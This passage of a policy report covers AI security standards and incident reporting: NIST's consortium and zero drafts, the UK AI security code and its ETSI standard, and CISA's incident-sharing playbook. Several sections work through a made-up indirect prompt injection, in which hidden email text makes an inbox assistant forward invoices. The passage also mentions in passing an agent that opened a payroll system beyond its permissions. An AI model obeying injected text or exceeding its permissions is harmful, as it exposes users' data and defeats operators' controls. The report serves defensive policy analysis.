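The fixed public statement in that amendment shows the shift. In 2023 NIST had sought metrics to promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", whereas members may now say that they are helping to promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI". The task groups give security less prominence than the new wording suggests.

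| Task group | Its job | Connection with security |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Help show whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use | Only where the requirements include security |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Build a toolkit for assessing risks and impacts | None stated |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Identify gaps and open questions in evaluation science | None stated |
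| Bias effects and generative AI limitations (BENGAL) | Study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack | Direct, for language models used in intelligence analysis |
| Documentation cards | Write templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests | Could help trace poisoned data |
| Chemical and biological security | Share approaches to measuring such risks | Concerns misuse of models, not attacks on them |

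NIST describes only the chemical and biological group as "restarting". It does not present any of the other five as a continuation of an earlier area, although it says much of the consortium's previous work will continue. The model safety and security area has no obvious successor.

BENGAL comes closest. NIST will run it with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. An intelligence analyst might ask a language model to summarise 500 intercepted documents, one of which contains a hidden instruction to leave out any mention of a certain port. Ordinary companies, such as the firm with the inbox assistant, have the same problem. But NIST set the group's goal as the effective use of language models for intelligence analysis, so a method that works for the analyst may not reach those companies in a usable form.

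More security work could happen out of most members' sight. The relaunch notice provides for separate research groups on national security, with additional security requirements and participation at NIST's "sole discretion", according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*. This is a reasonable way to handle secrets, but it would leave outsiders even less to examine. For public guidance on securing AI systems, NIST has mostly relied instead on the open communities that adapt its catalogue of security controls.

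### Zero drafts

One of the relaunched groups works on a zero draft, the kind of preliminary standard that NIST plans to hand to private bodies. NIST announced the pilot project in March 2025. Companies and others had told it that AI standards took too long, and also that too few kinds of people helped to write them. These complaints pull against each other, since a committee usually gets slower as it grows. NIST's answer is to gather opinions widely before the formal committee begins. NIST sets out the steps:

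1. It proposes topics and asks which ones matter most and what a standard on them should cover.
2. It publishes a concept paper or outline for each topic it selects.
3. It collects comments on the outline and writes a first draft.
4. It revises the draft after further comments.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal.

*AI Standards Zero Drafts* (2026), by Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, lists the consortium as one of four sources of input on zero drafts. The others are email, listening sessions hosted by outside organisations, and a separate working group that coordinates AI standards. Anyone can comment by email or at a listening session.

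NIST's zero-draft process leaves a better record of who asked for what than the consortium does. Written suggestions on a zero draft become part of the public record, and NIST may acknowledge significant contributions in the finished text. If NIST weakens a sentence at a vendor's request, a reader may be able to find that request with some searching.

NIST offered four topics and took up two. One of the two it set aside was technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks. That topic had also disappeared from the consortium's agreement. NIST says it may return to the topic if it extends the pilot.

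The draft on documentation has progressed further. It gives guidance on what to publish about AI models and datasets, and lists fields that a developer should or could fill in. This would help the carmaker from the earlier example check for poisoned photographs, provided the supplier names its sources. NIST released an initial version in July 2026, took comments until 16 September, and said the next revision might be the last. NIST will then submit the text to a standards body, according to *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) by ANSI, which coordinates private standards in the US. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026) is credited to Amironesei and Dunietz, so in this case too outsiders advised and people at the convening agency did the writing.

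The draft on testing was still an outline when NIST updated the project's page on 30 July 2026. It will give a general framework for planning tests without covering particular methods, so it is unlikely to explain how to test for prompt injection. NIST will send it to INCITS/AI, the private committee that represents the US in SC 42, the international subcommittee on AI standards.

The pilot took 16 months to produce its first full draft, which is not obviously fast. The formal stage follows, and the international standards organisation ISO normally allows about three years for a new standard, so a text that enters the system in early 2027 might become an international standard around 2030. Whether a zero draft saves time depends on how long a committee would have needed without one, and nobody will know that until at least one has gone through.

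### Stalled, redirected, or both

For a company that had signed the agreement to help secure AI systems, the consortium had stalled in the ordinary sense. Its full activities were due to resume only about 20 months after the plenary. NIST had said in December 2024 that it expected to open applications the following year, but it missed that date by five months. Members may have continued some work in between, as their input to the zero drafts suggests. The consortium has not stalled by the strict test in the first section, because NIST has not wound it up and never announced a date by which members would finish a document.

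The consortium was set up to help carry out an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. A later administration kept the members and the contract but rewrote the goals. The contract, a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), makes this fairly easy, because the convenor can change the purpose by sending every member an amendment. Members who object can decline to sign, but they have no vote on the wording.

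The change of administration probably explains both the delay and the consortium's change of purpose. NIST had little reason to finish documents based on the old goals until the new administration had decided what it wanted from the consortium, and AI 800-1 was the most visible document affected. The documentation draft is the closest to completion in late 2026. NIST could start it in 2025 because it depended on neither the old goals nor the new ones.

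## 2023–2026: The UK's AI security code and the European standard made from it

The British government has already done what NIST is attempting with its zero drafts. It wrote a text on AI security and gave it to a standards body, which published a standard based on it within a year. The government had earlier used the same method for a code on consumer devices, parts of which later became law. There is little sign that ministers intend to make the AI code law.

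### Guidelines from 18 countries

The work began with the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, a joint text by the American agency CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC led the drafting, and the guidelines came out on 26 November 2023 in the US and 27 November in Britain.

NCSC announced that agencies from 17 other countries would endorse the guidelines, making 18 with the UK. CISA (2023) counted 23 organisations because some countries have more than one cyber agency. ASIS's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* lists 16 countries besides the US and UK: seven in Europe (France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Norway, Estonia and the Czech Republic), five in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand), and Canada, Chile, Israel and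 Nigeria. ASIS, an association of security professionals, also names six vendors among the contributors (Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir), but the credit doesn't show which sentences they suggested.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) covers four stages in the life of an AI system: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The guidelines apply both to companies that train their own models and to those that build on someone else's, so they would cover the firm behind the inbox assistant from the first section even if it rented its model from OpenAI. But their advice is broad, so an auditor would struggle to decide whether a company had followed it.

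### The call for views

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned this advice into something closer to a checklist. On 15 May 2024 it published a draft code of practice and asked for comments until 9 August. It planned to make the code voluntary and use it as the basis for an international standard.

DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) reports 123 responses. Organisations sent 68% of them, including trade associations that answered for their members. Among the individuals, 44% were cyber security or IT professionals and 20% were academics. Of the 72 respondents that disclosed their headquarters location, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America, 11% in Asia and 7% in the rest of Europe.

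Of the 116 who answered the main question, 80% supported the plan and 11% opposed it. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted the security requirements to be compulsory immediately. DSIT cited the level of support as its reason for keeping the code voluntary. On a separate question, 64% of 98 respondents agreed with DSIT's analysis of the alternatives.

Respondents were more divided on whether the draft was detailed enough. Of 107, 45% thought it was, 32% did not and 23% did not know. DSIT described the 45% as "a majority" and kept the code at roughly the same level of detail. It commissioned a separate implementation guide instead, mainly for smaller companies. Kainos, an IT company that sells AI services, wrote the guide, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each version.

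DSIT also asked organisations whether the code would cost them money. Of 65 that answered, 62% expected it would, but very few gave figures.

### What changed in the text

Between 83% and 90% of respondents supported each of the draft's 12 principles, so most disagreement was about individual provisions. The table lists the main changes that affect security.

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Code, January 2025 |
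|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Four provisions, with detail on red-teaming | Two shorter provisions on testing before deployment and on independent testers |
| Staff training | Fixed time periods | No time periods |
| Restoring a system to a known good state after an attack | Required | Recommended |
| Hashes that let others check a model's components | Recommended | Required |
| Guidance for users on a system's limits | Recommended | Required |
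| Retiring a model or transferring it to a new owner | No principle | A new 13th principle |

The cut to testing looks most like a concession to industry. Respondents had called the provisions too prescriptive, and DSIT added that there was no agreed international framework for red-teaming. That was a fair point in 2024, but a government that hopes to write an international standard could have tried to develop such a framework. The changes on hashes and user guidance, by contrast, added work for developers.

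Attributing any of this to particular companies is harder than it was with NIST's Generative AI Profile. NIST published the comments it received, whereas DSIT's response groups the comments DSIT received by theme and does not name who made them. DSIT also tested the revised code with "close stakeholders within industry and across government" before publishing it, but did not report what they said.

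The response is not a fully reliable record of the changes either. DSIT said that feedback had led it to turn a recommendation on continuously monitoring infrastructure into a requirement, but it is still a recommendation in the published code. This could be a mistake or a late change of mind.

### Thirteen principles

DSIT published the final text, *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), on 31 January 2025. It has 72 provisions under 13 principles. The code uses "shall" for requirements, which anyone following it must meet, and "should" for recommendations. Of the provisions, 49 contain a "shall".

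| Principle | Example of a requirement | Provisions with a "shall" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness | Train staff on AI security according to their roles | 4 of 5 |
| 2. Design for security | Assess the security risks before deciding to build a system | 8 of 9 |
| 3. Evaluate threats | Tell operators about threats the developer cannot resolve | 5 of 7 |
| 4. Enable human responsibility | Build and verify the technical measures that human oversight relies on | 1 of 5 |
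| 5. Protect assets | Keep an inventory of models, data and other assets | 6 of 7 |
| 6. Secure the infrastructure | Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | 5 of 6 |
| 7. Secure the supply chain | Justify in writing the use of a poorly documented model | 6 of 6 |
| 8. Document data, models and prompts | Record where public training data came from | 3 of 6 |
| 9. Test and evaluate | Test every system before releasing it | 2 of 6 |
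| 10. Communicate with users | Tell them how the system will use and store their data | 4 of 5 |
| 11. Maintain updates | Provide security updates where possible | 2 of 4 |
| 12. Monitor behaviour | Log what the system and its users do | 1 of 4 |
| 13. Dispose of data and models | Delete data securely when retiring a model | 2 of 2 |

The requirements are most extensive where a company can comply by producing documents, as with supply chains, and least extensive on testing, monitoring and human oversight. For example, developers must test their systems but don't have to hire outside testers, and operators must keep logs but don't have to analyse them.

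The code's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software, but none of the 72 provisions uses the term. The closest is provision 2.2, which says developers and operators "shall ensure" that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks. Nobody can guarantee this for prompt injection, because of the weakness of language models described in the first section. The code covers theft of model weights in one sentence, which requires "proportionate protections" where the weights could be confidential.

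Provisions about records and permissions are easier to apply. Provision 8.2, for example, covers public training data. A fictional developer, Hazel Vision, makes the sign-reading model in the carmaker's cameras and trains it on photographs from the internet. The code requires Hazel to document how it obtained the photographs, where they came from and how it used them. It also recommends recording each source page's URL and the date and time of collection.

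Suppose researchers then report that someone slipped doctored stop signs into one public collection between 3 and 9 March. If Hazel followed the recommendation, it can search its records for that collection and those dates, find 1,200 suspect photographs, retrain the model without them and warn the carmaker. If it met only the requirement, it might have recorded just "photographs from public image collections, gathered this spring, used to train the sign classifier". Hazel would have complied, but it could not tell whether it had the doctored photographs. Most of the provision's security value therefore comes from the recommendation, which is optional.

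Provision 2.6 covers AI systems that connect to other systems. Developers and operators must grant only the permissions that the AI system needs to function, and must assess the risk of granting them. The inbox assistant only summarises email, so its developer lets it read messages but not send them. This does not prevent the injection, so when the email with the hidden instruction arrives, the model may still try to forward the last ten invoices. The mail server will block the attempt because the assistant's account cannot send anything.

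A year later the company wants the assistant to answer routine messages. Sending is now part of its function, so the developer may allow it after assessing the risk. The assistant could draft replies for an employee to approve. Because human oversight would then be a safeguard, provision 4.3 would require the developer to build and check the approval step so that the assistant cannot bypass it. But the developer decides what the product is for. If it advertises a fully automatic assistant, the code gives it a reason to grant the permission to send, and its own risk assessment is the only limit on that decision.

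### From Whitehall to ETSI

DSIT submitted the code and the guide to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body based in France. It chose ETSI because ETSI gives industry a key role, publishes its standards free of charge and usually works fast. Some respondents had preferred other standards bodies.

ETSI's committee on securing AI completed a technical specification, TS 104 223, on 15 April 2025, only ten and a half weeks after DSIT published the code. SecurityBrief UK's *ETSI sets global baseline for AI cyber security with new standard* (2025) reported that the specification had 13 principles and 72 requirements, the same numbers as the British code. In September ETSI submitted a revised draft to a three-month approval procedure. It adopted the result as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025 and announced it on 15 January 2026.

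An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification itself. A European Standard also needs a vote of the national standards organisations, as SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports. Companies that belong to ETSI can send staff to its committees, so vendors can help write the standard, but they have no vote of their own at the last stage, though they can lobby their national organisation. CADE, a civil society project on digital governance, says the formal review gives the standard a stronger status.

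After the vote, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European Standard, still repeats the 72 British provisions almost word for word. It also keeps some of the drafting errors. The definition of end users still refers to "the voluntary Code", although the document is now a standard, and the definition of "affected entities" still covers people and technologies that AI systems do not directly affect.

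ETSI's additions include an explanation of how the standard's roles relate to those in the EU's AI Act. A developer can be a "provider" under the act, and an operator can be a "deployer", or a provider if it changes the system. This explanation helps a company that must follow both, but it has no legal effect.

The biggest change between the specification and the European Standard is in the status of vendors' own documents. The British code had listed guidance by Google, Cisco, Amazon, OpenAI and Nvidia, among others, as further reading. In April 2025 ETSI moved these documents to the specification's list of "normative references", which are "necessary for the application" of a specification. Taken literally, this meant a company needed a beta version of OpenAI's safety framework and a description of an Nvidia software tool to apply the specification. The European Standard lists the same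 documents as informative, so a company can conform without them.

ETSI has not published who asked for either move. The vendors had an interest in the first, which gave their documents formal status, and their competitors had an interest in the second. But the committee was converting a British policy paper into ETSI's format in a few weeks, and it could easily have put a reading list under the wrong heading. Otherwise, the versions offer hardly any evidence that vendors reshaped the text at ETSI. If they influenced it, they probably did so earlier, in the 2023 guidelines and the responses to DSIT.

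Two companion documents help people use the standard. The British implementation guide was to become an ETSI technical report, TR 104 128. TS 104 216 explains how to evaluate an AI system against the standard's provisions, so auditors would not have to devise their own method.

In DSIT's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), the government promised to update its code and guide to mirror ETSI's versions. It does not appear to have done so, but the texts are so similar that the delay makes little difference to users.

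### The consumer-device precedent

An earlier UK government code had also become a European standard. In October 2018 the government published a voluntary code for makers of internet-connected consumer products, such as baby monitors, doorbells and smart speakers. Under the first three of its 13 guidelines, companies were to use no default passwords, give the public a way to report vulnerabilities and keep software updated. ETSI turned the code into a specification and then into a European Standard, EN 303 645. Manufacturers were slow to adopt the guidelines voluntarily, and the government decided to legislate.

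| Step | Consumer devices | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary British code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI technical specification | February 2019 | April 2025 |
| European Standard | June 2020 | December 2025 |
| Act of Parliament | December 2022 | None |
| Legal duty in force | 29 April 2024 | None |

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations made only the subjects of the code's first three guidelines compulsory. A manufacturer may not sell products that share a default password. It must publish a contact for reporting vulnerabilities and state the minimum period for which it will provide security updates, though the law does not set the length of that period. A company that breaks the rules risks a penalty of up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A manufacturer can satisfy the regulations by following the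 matching provisions of the ETSI standard, an arrangement much like the EU's presumption of conformity.

The device code took 20 months to become a European Standard, and the AI code took just over ten. If legislation followed the device code's timetable, an act on AI security would arrive in mid-2028, so the absence of one in late 2026 is weak evidence that none is coming. The measures ministers have been putting into law in the meantime are better evidence of whether one will.

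### Legislation without the code

When DSIT published the code, ministers told the UK Parliament that they planned separate legislation for the most powerful AI systems. Neither that plan nor the one they pursued in late 2026 involved making the code compulsory.

On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government was considering adding AI measures to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as healthcare, energy and drinking water. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) gave the examples of reporting near misses, reducing AI risks across organisations and studying AI incidents. The statement does not mention the AI code or the ETSI standard. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

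On 19 October the government tabled an amendment meant to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow. Smith's opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

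The bill and the code deal with different problems. DSIT limited the code to protecting AI systems from attack and expressly excluded the security risks that AI creates for others. By October 2026 ministers were mainly worried about those risks, such as attackers who use AI and agents that act beyond their instructions. Provision 2.6 of the code, on permissions, is relevant to agents, but the code was not written with agents in mind. The device law, by contrast, dealt with the same problem that the device code had described.

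The code could still gain legal force through the secondary legislation. Officials who write security rules for hospitals that use AI would have a European Standard and an evaluation method ready to cite. They would probably have to choose a few provisions, as with devices, because many are too vague to enforce. Provision 6.4 requires companies to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, as device makers already must, and an inspector can check this without testing the system. Checking whether a system withstands adversarial attacks would take a test and an agreed pass mark.

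The government's general plan for cyber security may reveal more. Officials first meant to publish it by the end of 2025 but have postponed it several times. They now aim for 9 December 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*).

### Buyers, auditors and evidence of use

Without a law, the code could gain force through purchasing or certification. Some respondents in 2024 suggested a certification scheme to prove adherence and government purchasing rules that promote the code. DSIT committed to neither, but replied that it was working with colleagues on procurement and talking to the certification industry about contributing to the standard.

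In September 2025 DSIT published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, on building a market for outside checks of AI systems. Auditors would need standards to check against, and EN 304 223 is an obvious candidate for security. But the roadmap does not give audited companies a certificate, and it is unclear whether any British public buyer requires the code in its contracts.

The code can spread from customer to supplier. Under provision 2.7, a company that uses an outside provider has to investigate it and should make sure it follows the code. A bank that adopted the code would therefore have a reason to write it into its contracts with AI suppliers, and those suppliers would have the same reason to write it into theirs. But checking that a supplier follows the code is only a recommendation, so any of these companies can choose not to do it.

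Adoption by national standards organisations does not show that anyone uses the standard, because they are required to adopt it. Estonia has had ETSI's text as a national standard since 31 December 2025, and Slovenia adopted it in 2026. National organisations had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The Estonian catalogue lists no directive or regulation connected with it. The standards meant to give companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act are a separate project.

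The evidence on uptake by companies is thin. DSIT studied the British market and found a significant number of firms selling services that correspond to parts of the code, but this measures the supply of those services, not demand. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes who contributed to the standard and who could use it, but names no one who does. In September 2026, the headings in DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) included a pledge on cyber resilience for businesses and the growth of Cyber Essentials, the government's general security certificate, but not the AI code. The government can measure uptake of Cyber Essentials by counting certificates. A hospital that wants to know whether its AI supplier follows the code would probably have to ask the supplier and judge for itself whether the answer is accurate.

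## 2024–2026: CISA's exercises and playbook for sharing AI incidents

The British code mostly covers what a company should do before anyone attacks its AI system. In 2024 the US cyber agency CISA began working with companies on what to do after an attack, including whom to tell and how much can stay private. It worked through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies for joint planning and sharing information about live threats. JCDC's AI branch, JCDC.AI, ran two exercises and then led the writing of a playbook, which CISA published in January 2025.

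### Two rehearsals

Both were tabletop exercises, in which people from different organisations talk through an invented attack without touching real systems. The first took place on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. It lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 AI experts, according to CISA. CyberScoop (2024) reported that the participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Defense Department, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM, Palantir, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, and that the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

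The participants worked through a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system and practised passing information between their organisations. They told Axios that their main lesson was that such an attack needs a different playbook from a typical hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). Investigators of an ordinary break-in look for malicious software or a stolen password, but the only evidence of a prompt injection may be a sentence in an email that the AI system followed as an instruction.

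Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second exercise later that year at its California headquarters. It concerned financial services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*. CISA used it to test a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were introducing AI, as CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains. About 150 specialists attended the two exercises.

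Rehearsal is a good way to test a document that people will need in a hurry, probably better than the comment letters NIST relies on. But the choice of banks may have skewed the test, because banks have large security teams and a checklist that suits them could still be too long for a small water utility.

### From report to response

CISA released the playbook on 14 January 2025, six days before the Biden administration left office. It is entirely voluntary. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) excludes AI fairness, ethics and risks to life, health, property or the environment, which leaves attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. The process has four steps:

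1. Partners share information routinely, before anything has gone wrong. CISA wants to hear about malicious activity, trends and research that is about to appear.
2. After an incident, a company works through a checklist and emails the result to the JCDC. It can also use CISA's encrypted web form, in which case a partner should alert its JCDC contact by email. Methods of exploiting a flaw that are not yet public go through a separate page for reporting vulnerabilities. Companies outside the partnership can write to the same email address.
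3. CISA sorts the reports, checks and analyses them, removes identifying details and adds what it knows from elsewhere.
4. CISA decides how to respond. It may warn other victims, publish an alert, share ways of detecting the attack, or work with partners against the servers that the attackers use.

The sender decides how widely a report may be shared and marks it using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that security teams use worldwide. Red restricts a report to the people who receive it. Amber lets them pass it to colleagues and clients who need it, or only to colleagues if the sender adds the word "strict". Green allows sharing within the security community, and clear allows anyone to publish the report. The labels are a convention and have no legal force of their own.

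### An incident on the checklist

Suppose a fictional haulage company, Maple Freight, has bought the inbox assistant from the first section and lets it send messages. On 10 November 2026 an email arrives with an instruction in white text, and the assistant forwards ten invoices to an outside address. A few hours later an accounts clerk finds a sent message that nobody at Maple wrote. The checklist has nine headings, and Maple might fill them in like this:

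| Heading | Some of the details CISA requests | Maple's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Attack, attempt or suspicion; degree of confidence | Successful attack, confirmed, seen directly |
| First detection | Way in, times, addresses, samples | By email at 02:14 UTC; outside address and original email attached |
| System and network vulnerabilities | Flaws that attackers are using | Assistant follows hidden text; no entry in the public catalogue of flaws |
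| Affected AI | Model name, version and developer; other platforms in use | Product name and version; underlying model unknown |
| Affected users | Victims, data lost, severity, systems within the model's reach | Seven customers, ten invoices, moderate harm; assistant could also read calendars |
| Broader impacts | Spread to other systems, effects on suppliers | No spread found; the product's other users may be at risk |
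| Mitigations | What the company has fixed and how | Permission to send withdrawn the same morning |
| Attacker | Identity, techniques, confidence | Unknown; indirect prompt injection |
| Technical data | The malicious prompt and the model's response | Full hidden text and the message that the assistant sent |

The last entry is probably the most useful, because another company can search its own mail for the hidden sentence and find out within minutes whether it received the same attack. Under the heading on affected AI, Maple can name the product it bought but not the model inside it. Only the supplier can identify the model, unless it has already given Maple a software bill of materials with the G7's fields for models.

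Maple labels the report amber and sends it. CISA might find that two other firms have reported the same outside address. It could then remove all three firms' names from the reports and share the address and the hidden text with partners that need them. It could also contact the assistant's developer, which may not know about the problem.

Some of the details CISA requests apply to ordinary hacking, so Maple has nothing to write about changes to file extensions or to the Windows registry, a database of system settings that malicious software often alters. This matters little because CISA accepts incomplete reports. An agent that exceeds its permissions with no attacker involved, like the one that opened the payroll system in the first section, is harder to report. The checklist is written for incidents with an attacker, and a firm could reasonably conclude that this incident is not one to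 report to CISA. In October 2026 CISA helped write separate voluntary guidance on containing AI models during tests, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

### Evidence of use

On the day it released the playbook, CISA quoted praise for it from executives at Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Stability AI, HiddenLayer and Protect AI. The last two companies specialise in securing AI systems, so they benefit when officials draw attention to attacks on AI. In its alert, CISA also asked partners to build the playbook into their procedures and send feedback. Neither the praise nor the request shows that organisations have adopted the playbook.

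The obvious measure of whether the playbook works would be the number of AI incidents that companies report, but neither the press release nor the fact sheet commits CISA to publishing it. CISA also removes identifying details, so an alert that began with a report like Maple's might not mention the report. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the playbook is working or going unused.

Indirect evidence suggests that voluntary reporting falls short of what officials want. On 12 November 2026 the White House's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. The playbook mainly covers attacks on AI rather than attacks that use it, but the government would have less need to discuss getting more reports if these industries already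 volunteered plenty.

Companies also have reason to doubt that reporting helps. Sam Kinch, a former security official at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, welcomed the playbook in CyberScoop's *CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration*, but wrote that reports from companies and local governments had often taken weeks or months to get from the department to partners such as the FBI and the military's Cyber Command. Kinch now advises clients at Tanium, a security company, but had little obvious commercial reason to criticise his former department. In its fact sheet, CISA encourages partners to share "early and often" but sets no time limits for its own steps. In Maple's case, a three-week delay would make the report nearly useless, since an attacker can change an email address in seconds.

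Kinch was also concerned about trust. After the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, many firms worried that regulators would use their disclosures against them. In the playbook, CISA responded by citing a law that protects companies when they share information.

### The law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency, lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government for security purposes, regardless of any other law. Information shared this way keeps its legal privilege and proprietary status. It is exempt from freedom of information requests, and regulators may not use it for enforcement. The law also protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing, including antitrust claims that could arise when competitors exchange information about an attack.

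The protection depends on the type of information. The outside address and hidden text in Maple's table would probably count as threat indicators, but its estimate of the harm to customers and its description of the assistant might not. CISA acknowledges in its fact sheet that the law covers AI-related information only if it fits the two definitions, so a cautious lawyer would check each row of the table before Maple shared it.

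The fact sheet did not mention that the law was due to expire less than nine months later, on 30 September 2025. Congress let it lapse then and once more since, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Lawmakers have revived it through short extensions in government funding bills. The latest runs to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). The law would protect a report Maple sent on 10 December, but might not protect one sent on 14 December unless Congress extends it first.

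Hardly anyone in Congress opposes the law itself. A House committee voted unanimously in 2025 to renew it until 2035, and the Senate has bipartisan bills to do much the same. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes how Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held up a long renewal. Paul wants to add an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which has little to do with companies reporting malicious addresses. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the law with the agency, which had contacts with social media companies under President Biden.

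In early November 2026, 35 industry groups, including banks and utilities, asked Congress to extend the legal protections for sharing cyber threat information (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). They wanted the renewal to run to 2035 and to be attached to the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Democrats won the Senate that month, so Paul will lose the chair in January 2027, but that is too late for the December deadline.

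The damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share information about attacks, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. The uncertainty may instead have discouraged organisations that had not yet started sharing. This probably matters more for AI than for other industries, because many of the companies with something to report are young and not used to telling the government about attacks.

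Daniel would like Congress to renew the law unchanged for a few years and use the time to update it for AI. He thinks the existing definitions could be interpreted to cover much of what companies need to share, but wants new ones for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. The attacker may use only ordinary paid accounts, so it is less clear what counts as a threat indicator.

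### The end of the council framework

The 2015 law protects the information that companies share, while the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) protected their meetings with officials. DHS set up CIPAC in 2006, and it worked mainly through councils for the 16 sectors the government considers critical, such as water and energy. A US law on advisory committees normally requires balanced membership and public records. CIPAC was exempt, so a water company could tell officials about an unrepaired weakness without doing so publicly. Its records were still open to freedom of information requests, according to an opinion piece in CyberScoop.

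These rules are nearly the opposite of what US law expects of standards organisations, but they work well for discussing a weakness in a water plant.

DHS ended CIPAC in March 2025, after an executive order of 19 February, according to CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)*. Smart Cities Dive reports that, according to industry representatives, their sectors then stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with the government. The playbook's protections come from the 2015 law, so Maple could still use it to report an incident. But ending CIPAC made it harder to hold the frank meetings where companies and officials get to know one another, and a company is more likely to email a report to people it knows.

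The replacement took more than a year. In July 2026, CISA announced the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It has four types of council, including cross-sector ones for new threats. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, industries used to choose their own representatives, but CISA's director now has the final say over who joins. This should let CISA gather people faster, and it gives the agency more control over which companies it hears from.

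Sources disagree about whether CIPAC's legal protections carried over to the new framework. FDD writes that they did, but Smart Cities Dive reports that the liability protections did not. In WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration*, an official at the water industry's information-sharing centre called their absence "concerning". The sources may be describing different protections, since the exemption from the advisory committee rules did carry over. A company's lawyers would care about both the exemption and the liability protections. BSA, the software association that commented on the SBOM and NIST drafts, praised the new structure.

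ANCHOR-CI could suit AI better than CIPAC did. None of the 16 sectors is specifically for AI developers. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told Cybersecurity Dive in February 2026 that the new framework would give a voice to operators with no clear place in the old one. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, expects the government to eventually designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as critical infrastructure. But he told CyberScoop in August that it was still unclear whether the new councils would improve on the old ones.

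### A smaller agency

Legal protection is of limited use if CISA has too few staff to read the reports. Steps three and four of the playbook need analysts, and the second Trump administration has cut the agency's staff. In February 2026, CISA was working with DHS to hire more people, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In May, Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that CISA lacked the "bench strength" to help shape policy on AI threats. In October, he told Roll Call that the agency was sending out fewer alerts because it had less money and fewer staff.

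Alerts are most of what a company gets in return for a report. If Maple's email leads to a warning that protects other hauliers, those hauliers have a reason to report the next attack, but if no warning follows, Maple may not report again. CISA's standing in the government has also slipped. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) notes that the agency was missing from public discussions of the task force.

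### The planned AI centre

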